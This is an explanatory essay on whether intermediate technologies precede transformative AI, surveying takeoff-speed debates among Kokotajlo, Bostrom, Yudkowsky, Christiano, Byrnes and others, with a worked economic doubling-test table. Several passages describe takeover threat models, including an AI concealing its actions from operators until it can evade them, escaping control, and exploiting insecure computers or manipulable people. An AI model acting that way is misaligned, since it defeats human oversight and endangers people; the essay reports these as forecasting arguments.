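# Intermediate technologies and the path to transformative technological change

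## What intermediate technologies are, and the charge that forecasts neglect them

Many forecasts of radical technological change focus on one decisive invention, usually an AI as capable as a human being or a working computer model of a whole human brain. An intermediate technology is one that arrives before that invention and may change the world or the path to the invention. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) noted that changes in this intermediate period are easily overlooked. People reasoning about advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) imagine it by default in a world basically like the present, he wrote, even though "almost everyone agrees" that the world will be importantly different by then.

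His complaint concerns a habit more than a belief. Few people would defend the idea that technology will stand still until AGI turns up. The present slips back in anyway, presumably because it is the only world whose governments, companies and laboratories anyone can describe in detail. Other critics go further than Kokotajlo did. They hold that weaker or partial technologies will arrive first and change the world, and that these changes will alter who builds the decisive technology and what it does. (The economist E. F. Schumacher used the phrase "intermediate technology" for small-scale tools for poor countries, which is a different subject.)

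### The decisive technologies

AGI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do, though definitions vary. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the future of AI, uses the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and disclaims any precise definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's test, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), was whether a machine can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system might manage a range of tasks long before it could hold most jobs, so two people can disagree about what will precede AGI simply because they define AGI differently. Some of Kokotajlo's possibilities could count as either the decisive technology or a stage on the way to it, such as a fully general AI that is worse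 than a skilled human at everything, or one cleverer than any human but vastly too expensive for ordinary use.

Whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a model an "em". *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for a 2014 reading group, lists three requirements: sufficiently detailed scans, a way to turn the scans into a model, and enough hardware to run the model. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices past an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and researchers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron works. He thought the project needed very sophisticated technology but no deep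 new theory.

Most forecasts use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Bostrom defines it more broadly as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so an enhanced person or a well-run organisation could in principle qualify.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects to transformative ones. Transformative change means change comparable in scale to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Garfinkel's talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), which urges measured scepticism about such claims, opens with the same comparison. People call a takeoff "slow" or "fast" according to its length and shape, but these words conflate two questions. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of working notes on the debate, separates what the world looks like before takeoff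 from how quickly AI improves once takeoff has begun. Someone may expect a very fast takeoff and still expect weaker AI to have changed the world radically before it begins.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version into general use. It matters here because a technology can be invented long before it changes much. Fisher and Severini report that economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread across an entire economy, while most inventions affect only a few sectors.

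### Four kinds of intermediate technology

Among intermediate technologies, weaker or narrower AI gets the most attention. In 2020, Kokotajlo gave the example of software that autocompletes code much as a phone autocompletes text messages, and conjectured that it could multiply the productivity of software engineers. Programmers now use such software every day.

Another kind of intermediate technology is human enhancement. Genetic interventions might raise people's mental abilities. Kokotajlo noted that dramatic gains could have a large effect even if they reached only a small fraction of humanity. They might, for instance, speed up research projects that depend more on genius than on money or experience.

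Partial results on the way to brain emulation are another example. Biologists have mapped every connection between the neurons of *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm, but according to Kokotajlo, as of April 2020 nobody understood how neurons work well enough to simulate the worm's behaviour accurately. Even if nobody ever emulates a whole brain, a good low-level understanding of the brain could speed up the development of AI, especially AI that resembles brains.

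The remaining kind consists of tools for knowing, predicting and coordinating. Such a tool might become dramatically better than anything now available at predicting elections, military clashes or the results of research projects. Kokotajlo could not say what the overall effect would be. Fewer surprises might prevent needless conflicts, but a tool that only some people have might encourage them to start conflicts.

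The categories overlap, since a forecasting tool may well be a narrow AI, and a brain implant that improves its owner's thinking may also help researchers understand how brains work. Kokotajlo's full list also goes beyond technology to include wars and ideological upheavals.

### How forecasts came to centre on one invention

People thought technology was accelerating towards some limit before they thought a single machine would take it there. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and later expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Neither man attributed the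 change to a particular invention.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means the very fast progress that follows when AI does the research that improves AI. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

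This argument doesn't depend on what comes before the ultraintelligent machine, because its premises concern only what such a machine could do. Good also thought the gap between ordinary and ultraintelligent machines was small. He wrote that nobody would find it economical to build a machine of merely ordinary intellect, but that if anyone could, it seemed fairly probable that doubling the cost would make the machine ultraintelligent. That assumption leaves very little room for an intermediate stage just before ultraintelligence.

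The loop in Good's argument does not have to run inside one machine. Eric Drexler, an engineer first known for his writing on nanotechnology, described a different version in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his version, developers automate more and more of the work of AI research, and each improvement feeds back into the process. A whole base of technology then improves at an increasing pace without any one agent trying to improve itself. If Drexler is right, the acceleration that Good placed after the decisive invention could begin well before it.

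Good also considered the years before an ultraintelligent machine, when he expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and machines in very close partnership. In chess, for example, the machine would supply speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the player would supply imagination. He guessed that by about 1980 the partnership's feats would encourage donors to make large grants for further development. The paper that launched the idea of the intelligence explosion therefore also described how an intermediate technology could affect the path to the decisive one.

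Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the singularity firmly to superhuman minds. In 1983, Fisher and Severini recount, he argued that people could be surer of the singularity than of the technical process that would bring it about, and called that process "not important". Ten years later he took more interest in it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four means by which science might create greater-than-human intelligence:

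- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that von Neumann had apparently still been thinking of normal progress. Vinge thought superhuman minds were the essence of the event, and that without them the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

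Vinge also predicted that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite held truly productive jobs. He treated this as a sign that the singularity was approaching, and gave little space to how mass unemployment might affect the societies about to build superhuman machines. He took the enhancement of human minds much more seriously, and thought it was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

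Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lengthened the list to five routes: AI, whole-brain emulation, the enhancement of biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the number of routes served partly as evidence that humanity would reach superintelligence by one of them. Grace's summary of the rest of that chapter, *SRG 4*, reports that Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, because of the health risks and because eyes, ears and speech are already hard to compete with. Enhanced people might reach a weak form of superintelligence. In *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's argument, arrows run from biological enhancement and better organisations to progress on AI and emulation, and only AI and emulation lead to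 full superintelligence.

Yet Bostrom did consider the order in which technologies might arrive. In The Conversation, he said he expected a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, before a faithful one. He thought that research on emulation would probably lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying it closely, before it produced even a crude emulation. He suggested that the most attractive path might be to enhance human beings first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence, even though smarter computer scientists would also make it arrive sooner.

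So the charge that these writers never noticed anything short of the decisive technology is false. A narrower charge has more merit. Writers from Good to Bostrom treat an earlier technology mostly as a possible route to superintelligence, and less often as something that has already remade the economy or politics by the time superintelligence arrives. Bostrom's wish for wiser overseers is an exception, since it concerns who would be in charge at that time.

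### Four claims inside the charge

Issawiki quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who was puzzled that people do not talk about the various ways narrow AI might radically transform the world before AGI does. He wondered whether Drexler's work on AI services was an example of such discussion. The same page quotes Drexler, who found it extremely implausible that humanity would encounter high-level AI without first encountering AI that a group of ingenious, well-resourced people could use to decisive effect. He thought that those who still expected weak precursors had either failed to learn from the actual course of AI development or failed to imagine how people could exploit intermediate levels of AI.

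Remarks like these bundle together four claims, and each of them can be true or false whatever the truth of the others.

One claim is that intermediate technologies come first. This is nearly a truism in general, but it is substantive in particular cases. If everything else needed for brain emulation were ready when the last missing piece arrived, a faithful emulation might follow with little in between. The dispute over whether emulation would arrive in one step is about this possibility. Another case is the prediction that improved human beings will precede superintelligent machines. The historical record of discontinuities, which are jumps in a technology's performance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, is also relevant. Where such jumps are common, there may be no useful weaker version to arrive early.

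Whether these technologies change the world a great deal is a separate question. The roundworm's wiring diagram came long before any human brain emulation, and ordinary life went on as before. People who believe in a sudden, decisive technology disagree on this point with those who expect weaker AI to transform the world first. A third group expects only gradual diffusion, with no decisive technology. If they are right, "intermediate" is the wrong word, because there is no decisive technology for these to precede. The most direct evidence available is what partly capable AI has changed by the end of 2026.

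Whether forecasters neglect intermediate technologies has to be checked against what they wrote, and the answer depends on what counts as including them. Good, Vinge and Bostrom all name earlier technologies, but they do less well if a forecaster must also trace the consequences of those technologies through to the world in which the decisive one appears. The current views of rival forecasters need to be checked in the same way.

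The remaining claim is that the omission makes the forecast, or a plan based on it, wrong. This does not follow even if the rest of the charge is true. The effects of early changes may fade, or the decisive technology may overwhelm them. How far they last is a matter of path dependence, which means that a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events even after their causes are gone. A planner also gains little from including technologies whose order nobody can foresee. Kokotajlo accepted that people can instead reason in abstract terms that hold up whatever happens, and said that he mostly did so himself. He therefore thought he might find some easy gains in imagining particular changes and checking his reasoning against them, and he drew up his list as a start. If people can influence the order as well as foresee it, the omission matters more, because it leaves out the option of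 differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

A forecast can also be accurate despite an omission that ruins the plans based on it. Kokotajlo labelled each of his possibilities by what it might change, including the time until advanced AI, the technical difficulty of making AI safe, how easily the people involved could coordinate, and how chaotic the world would be. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, and agrees that this could go very badly. He hopes that by then people will have a robust collection of highly capable AI services to help them detect and contain it. A forecaster who left out those services could be right about the agent, and even the year it arrives, but still prepare for a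 world without those tools.

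## The view that earlier technologies matter little because the decisive one comes suddenly

Some forecasters leave earlier technologies out on purpose. When Kokotajlo wrote that almost everyone expects an importantly different world by the time AGI arrives, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, asked him why he thought so. Bensinger wrote in a comment on the post that he assumed by default that the world would still look much as it does now "in strategically relevant ways". He strongly endorsed thinking about big possible changes, but saw no strong reason to assume that they would happen.

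Kokotajlo answered that he might have been overconfident, since he had generalised from the people he had talked to, and that he had a somewhat low bar for strategic relevance. A country might have driverless cars and an AI tutor for every child while the same few laboratories race to build AGI, with no better idea of how to control it. Whether that world is importantly different depends largely on the bar. Kokotajlo could fairly say that it is, and Bensinger could fairly disagree because the race and the control problem remain the same.

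### The argument as premises

Written out, the case for ignoring earlier technologies is short:

1. Capability has a threshold. At some point a modest improvement turns an AI with limited effects into one that can take control of events.
2. Below the threshold, AI has small effects, or effects that do not bear on the outcome.
3. The time between crossing the threshold and taking control is too short for diffusion, so nothing just below the threshold can spread into general use first.

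The premise about effects below the threshold has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, earlier AI changes almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, came close to this in 2021, when he said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. In the weak version, earlier AI may change a great deal, but nothing that decides the outcome. Yudkowsky fell back on this version when he considered particular cases. He granted that somebody might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months, and even that crude AI might somehow double world output over four years, but he said everyone would still die in either case.

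Bensinger's comment fits the weak version, since it concerns only strategically relevant changes. How much AI has already changed offices and schools is an argument against the strong version but not the weak one.

### Nuclear piles and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky made these remarks in a line-by-line reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence could. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the speed of takeoff matters because it affects how much time people have to prepare. In a gradual takeoff, they would see that something terrifying was happening before the situation became apocalyptic.

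Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors. Only an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. People had built and experimented with earlier nuclear systems but got little net power from them. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was a working aeroplane that merely flew 80 per cent slower.

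A nuclear pile's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Yudkowsky compared a factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the lower factor shrinks the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, while the higher factor multiplies it by about 22,000. An AI that improves itself might behave similarly. If each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one more of the same size, progress peters out, but if it leads to slightly more than one, progress keeps accelerating. So a mediocre self-improver may well come before a great one, as Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky thought the gap might be a month or even an hour.

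He objected more broadly that smooth progress in technology need not produce smooth progress in ability or smooth growth in impact. An AI built with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability of one built with all 20. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery, but they have nowhere near 10 per cent of the human effect on the world.

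Ability can also grow without any visible effect. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, because its operators might catch it. Regulation also holds back weaker systems. Yudkowsky argued that AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time when getting permission to sell the vaccine takes years. He thought the company that ended the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval.

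These examples show that Christiano's inference can fail, which was mostly Yudkowsky's purpose in giving them. He insisted that they were possibilities Christiano had not ruled out, and that his own view did not depend on any one of them. The examples do not show whether AI will resemble them. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas people who build AI will be. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still produced a small change in design that opened up a huge range of new abilities, so such changes exist.

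The Chicago pile and the Wright Flyer are better evidence that a technology can cross a threshold than that major effects soon follow. The pile went critical in December 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The Wrights flew in 1903, more than ten years before aeroplanes mattered in a major war. If AI is to move faster than this, it must have some property that reactors and aeroplanes lack. Yudkowsky thought this property was the ability to read and rewrite its own code and to run on far more hardware.

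Christiano also objected that the view yields hardly any predictions about what happens before the decisive technology arrives. He offered bets on how the value of coding assistants would grow, and Yudkowsky mostly declined to predict. Asked how surprised he would be if AI were "a pretty big deal" in ten years but still not AGI, Yudkowsky said only mildly. He could imagine self-driving cars, much better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions. Because the view is compatible with all these outcomes, it is hard to refute with the events of any particular year, and even dramatic events give it little support.

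### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reached a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that large language models, which power today's chatbots and agents, will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI will. He estimated that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance assume the opposite.

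Byrnes's evidence that another kind of AI is possible is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates it from a chimpanzee's. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. Engineers would not need to adapt an AI built on it to each new job, just as a person does not need a new brain to take up industrial design.

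He then gave rough estimates of what would follow the discovery. Training a human-level system from scratch might take about one consumer gaming chip. Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas he said *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI, implies millions. He guessed that this progression would last two years at most. At the low end, a single training run might go from one level to the other within a week.

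Byrnes argues that such an AI would look irrelevant until so late because it would learn differently from language models. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early, but he thinks their progress gets harder once they have absorbed what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He argues that most of the effort goes into reaching the level of a skilled human player, and that very little more takes the program far beyond it.

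Language models make the new technology easier to overlook, because nobody will give it much attention or funding until it can do things that language models cannot. So if Byrnes is right, today's AI makes the arrival of the decisive technology more surprising than it would otherwise have been, which is an odd result for an argument that earlier technology matters little.

He also expects no real deployment before superintelligence. A project that needs so little computing power has no urgent need for revenue, and its engineers would do better to improve the current model than to turn it into a product. By then the world would have better chips and cheaper, far more widespread language models, which people would take for granted as they do mobile phones. Some early version of the new AI might even earn money in robotics. Byrnes still calls this world "not wildly different from today's", so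 he too holds the weak version of the premise.

Byrnes held that earlier AIs would matter little even on a much less favourable assumption, that AGIs of middling ability arrive first and spread around the world for five years. He argued that they would not use up what Christiano and Yudkowsky call "free energy", the unexploited opportunities through which a new AI could gain power, such as poorly secured computers or easily manipulated people. How much free energy there is depends on the ability of the AI looking for it, so a superintelligence would find vast opportunities where a middling AI had found none, and could outbid or crush everything that came before. Adding more stages would not help, in his view, because at least one of the steps between them would still be big enough to have this effect.

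### Whether the new kind of AI could stay hidden

Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare where people can make a lot of money. His examples of ideas that could have come much earlier include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a problem can go unsolved for a long time, despite many people's efforts, and still turn out to have an elegant answer.

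Language models might also discover the new kind of AI themselves. Byrnes doubted this, and predicted that they would help only as search engines and programming libraries do. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, which looks like more than a search engine's contribution. Byrnes also said that he might not care if language models did make the discovery by themselves, because the danger he worries about begins afterward.

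The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed objection, in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He expects a worse version of the new AI to come first and people to combine it with language models, because the combination would be useful sooner. He thinks the new AI would first become workable at enormous scale, and that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much bigger cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

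Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core implies quick development. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet they took many years to build. He also reads the history of games differently, noting that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one.

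In his essay, Byrnes replies that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests efficiency, since early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain for the same result, and closing that gap would take time. Their disagreement depends on whether a very inefficient version of the new AI would already be worth running. If it would, people will run it and the world will have some warning.

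Another Astral Codex Ten essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), gives a different reason to expect continuity. In the past, new approaches have let progress continue after an old one ran out. If language models stop improving, the essay argues, the leading laboratories will try existing alternatives, and progress will most likely resume where it left off and at the same rate. The new approach would therefore be developed at the center of the industry, where everyone could see it. The essay also notes that most of the five years between the invention of the transformer, the design behind language models, and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the industry has now done. This gives some support to Byrnes's view that a new approach would reach its full effect quickly, though the essay weakens his argument that it would emerge from obscurity.

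Investors are already funding the alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long favoured loosely brain-inspired designs. His systems would learn by predicting a compressed, abstract version of the data instead of every word or pixel. Investment on this scale makes the whole search for a successor less likely to go unnoticed. Byrnes's scenario remains possible, since the design that works may not be one that investors have picked.

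### How its holders read the AI of 2025 and 2026

Progress in language models has not changed Byrnes's mind. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he argued that these models owe most of their abilities to imitating human text, and much less to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. He gave a hypothetical example in which imitation raises the chance of solving a problem from almost zero to 0.1 per cent, and practice then raises it to 90 per cent. Practice makes the model usable, but imitation has already done nearly all the narrowing down from random output.

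Byrnes applied the same idea to recent mathematics. When AI solved an open problem about distances between points, mathematicians who already had the background could quickly follow the solution using their existing concepts. AlphaZero, by contrast, went past centuries of accumulated knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. Byrnes doesn't see language models doing anything on that scale. He told a reader that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He said he was stating this without defending it and found it tricky to turn into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models will not invent technology centuries beyond the present and colonise the galaxy, but he only leans towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity.

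The one clear test of his position is therefore whether language models become superintelligent. Almost anything they achieve short of that is compatible with what he says.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier complained that the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff, yet the book gives the idea only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets one shot at the real test. Collier answered that people will have more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She added that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

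Yudkowsky told Collier that he does not think his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she withdrew her most extreme wording but still argued that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

Yudkowsky and Collier may be talking about different kinds of break. Yudkowsky's example of the AI that hides its actions doesn't require a jump in ability. Systems could improve steadily for ten years, and the first one able to escape its operators' control would still face a situation that none of its predecessors had faced. His argument therefore doesn't need rapid progress, but it still needs the claim that experience with the earlier systems fails to prepare anyone for that moment. Collier is right that the book needs to argue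 for this claim. Lawfare's review likewise lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among three questions the book leaves unsettled.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay on MIRI's website, is more hopeful about what researchers can learn from present systems. It says they are doing useful safety work on existing models, so nobody needs to rush ahead to find out what is coming. The essay recommends some planning for futures in which AI progresses slowly, for instance after a pause. Byrnes thinks deliberate caution could lengthen the takeoff he predicts by months at best.

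### Planning for the sudden path even if it is unlikely

Someone can doubt that the decisive technology will come suddenly and still choose to prepare for that possibility. Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut set out this reasoning, but reject it, in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). They call the sudden path a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement, and AGI arrives in a world much like the present one.

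One reason to prepare for this path is the belief that it is likely, because progress will be too quick for other technologies to develop and spread. The other is that work may do more good on this path. If AI has had only modest effects, few other people will be working on its dangers, so each person's work counts for more. The stakes are also extremely high, and the setting is fairly predictable because today's governments and companies will still be in place. Even if the sudden path has only a one-in-five chance, preparing for it is the better choice if a year's work does more than four times as much good there as on the other paths.

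Byrnes reasons partly this way. He regards the dangers of language models as the lesser problem, and one that most of the field is already working on. He says preparation for brain-like AI has to happen while it still looks obscure, and can start now because brains are available to study.

Researchers at Forethought doubt both halves of the case. They argue that present AI already seems close to being able to power important changes, that large jumps in technology are rare, and that products can spread quickly once they are good enough. They also think other paths offer plenty of leverage, because only people alive now can work on the first big changes, while people alive afterwards can work on the later ones, perhaps with huge amounts of AI labour to help them. They suspect that people who want to help are often poorly placed to do so in a silent explosion, even if it offers leverage in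 theory. They do not call the bet clearly wrong, but they worry that it gets too much attention because a world like the present is easier to picture than a transformed one.

In a short post introducing the article, Vaintrob wrote more bluntly that if earlier AI does transform the world, most of the preparation for advanced AI could turn out to be nearly worthless. People might wish they had planned for enormous political will, inadequate governments or large automated research projects.

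Changes in the world probably reduce the value of some kinds of preparation more than others. A plan that relies on particular officials, or on how governments now make decisions, loses most of its value if those have changed. Research on how to give a brain-like AI safe motives depends much less on who is in office, and would keep most of its value in a transformed world, provided somebody eventually builds such an AI.

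## The view that weaker AI transforms the world first

Yudkowsky's examples of nuclear piles and aeroplanes were replies to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which argued that AI will transform the world well before anyone builds a superintelligence. If he is right, economic and military change will already be very fast when someone builds one. Robin Hanson had defended a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2008, but he expected the first AIs to be emulations of human brains. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than emulation, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the person who took over the gradualist case.

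### Slightly worse versions

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. He also argues that the slightly worse AGI would change the world almost as much, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

The slightly worse AGI had a predecessor too, so repeating this reasoning turns a claim about two neighbouring versions into a forecast of a long, gradual increase in AI's effects. But neither premise determines how much time separates one version from the next. Suppose each version has 90 per cent of the effect of its successor. If a new version appears every month, the AI of a year earlier had 28 per cent of the effect of today's, which people would certainly have noticed. If a new version appears every week, the figure is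 less than half of 1 per cent. So Yudkowsky could accept both premises and still expect almost no warning.

Christiano therefore has to show that the versions will not come too close together, and he spends much of his case replying to people who think they will. Some expect AGI to improve itself very quickly. He answered that a slightly worse AGI would also improve itself, only more slowly. Others expect people to deploy AGI much faster than weaker AI, and he answered that a slightly worse AGI would take an intermediate time to deploy. Others think AGI depends on some secret ingredient, and he saw no reason to believe in one.

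He thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument against his view, though still a weak one. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage that was built to be useful would look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought that if it suddenly appeared in 2018, it would almost certainly give its owner a decisive advantage. But it would not appear suddenly, and its owner's rivals would have something nearly as good.

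He also thought history supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a jump.

Christiano drew practical conclusions from this view, and Issawiki tests them against a mixed case in which AI improves gradually until it is slightly below human level and then improves very suddenly. Two of the conclusions still hold in that case: it would become obvious that AI was going to transform the world well before it could kill everyone, and policymakers would have some time to respond.

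Christiano's other expectations are less secure. He expected people to have time to try different approaches to safety, but methods that work on narrow AI might fail on AGI. He also expected rivals to have nearly equal AI, so that no group could act decisively while using its own AGI in a very restricted way, but in the mixed case the first AGI might be far ahead of everything else. A gradual start is therefore good evidence about how much warning people will get, but weaker evidence about whether the warning will help them.

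### The doubling test

Christiano proposed a test to make the dispute measurable, and the record of his debate with Yudkowsky reproduces it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes more than 23 years.

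So a "slow" takeoff would still be far faster than any growth the world economy has ever seen. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. He described the opposing view as one in which growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30 per cent. Four years at 30 per cent would nearly triple world output and easily pass the test. (Yudkowsky rejected the description, since he expected no period of 3,000 per cent growth with people alive to measure it.)

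The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would meet the condition, because a year in which output doubles is normally also the last year of a four-year period in which it doubles.

In work for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for historical precedents for failing the test. He extended the test to other lengths of time, asking when world output had doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One likely case coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC. Output seems not to have doubled in the preceding 24,000 years, though records that old are sparse. The 300 years after 1300 do not technically qualify. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled during the 1,200 years that ended in 1200 and then fallen. If world output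 is the right thing to measure, a takeoff that fails Christiano's test would have very few precedents.

### Smooth progress that fails the test

The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a reason to doubt that he has. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows quickly, it may hardly affect total output until just before it dominates. AI's economic effects would then arrive quickly even though the technology had improved slowly.

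Suppose world output is 100, of which AI produces 1, and the other 99 grows by 3 per cent a year. After t years, total output is 99 × 1.03ᵗ + gᵗ, where g is the factor by which AI output grows each year. The table compares total output when AI output triples every year (g = 3) and when it grows fivefold (g = 5).

| Year | Other output | AI output (tripling) | World output (tripling) | AI output (fivefold) | World output (fivefold) |
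|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 1 | 100.0 | 1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 102.0 | 3 | 105.0 | 5 | 107.0 |
| 2 | 105.0 | 9 | 114.0 | 25 | 130.0 |
| 3 | 108.2 | 27 | 135.2 | 125 | 233.2 |
| 4 | 111.4 | 81 | 192.4 | 625 | 736.4 |
| 5 | 114.8 | 243 | 357.8 | 3,125 | 3,239.8 |
| 6 | 118.2 | 729 | 847.2 | 15,625 | 15,743.2 |

The intervals in the test can begin on any date, so the exact results fall between the rows. They are calculated as if the same growth rates held before year 0. When AI output triples, the economy passes the test because the first four-year doubling ends at year 4.09, about two months before the first one-year doubling begins at year 4.27.

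When AI output grows fivefold, the first one-year doubling of world output begins at year 2.19, when output is only 49 per cent higher than it was four years earlier. The first four-year doubling ends at year 2.75, more than six months later, so the economy fails the test that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins.

Yet AI output follows a smooth curve in both economies. In the one that fails, AI already accounts for 24 per cent of world output when the decisive year begins, up from 1 per cent a little over two years earlier. Almost everyone living there would say that AI had already changed something, but they might well say that they had had no time to prepare.

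The result even depends on the periods over which output is measured. If figures are available only for whole years, the fivefold economy passes the test. Its output more than doubles, from 96.3 in the year before the table starts to 233.2 in year 3, and does not double in a single year until year 4.

The dividing line in this example is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. AI's starting share affects the dates but not that figure. Christiano reached nearly the same answer in his reply to the essay. He wrote that if AI can perfectly substitute for people, the test is whether AI output is growing by more or less than about threefold a year, and he guessed that it was growing faster at the time.

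He also raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by the test. It had been 30 per cent when he wrote *Takeoff speeds* and was now 40 to 50 per cent, but almost all of that was for scenarios close to the dividing line. He gave less than 10 per cent to the sort of scenario Rob Bensinger had described, in which powerful AI arrives more or less out of nowhere. That scenario matters most for intermediate technologies, and he had become more confident that it would not happen, even though his overall estimate for a fast takeoff had risen.

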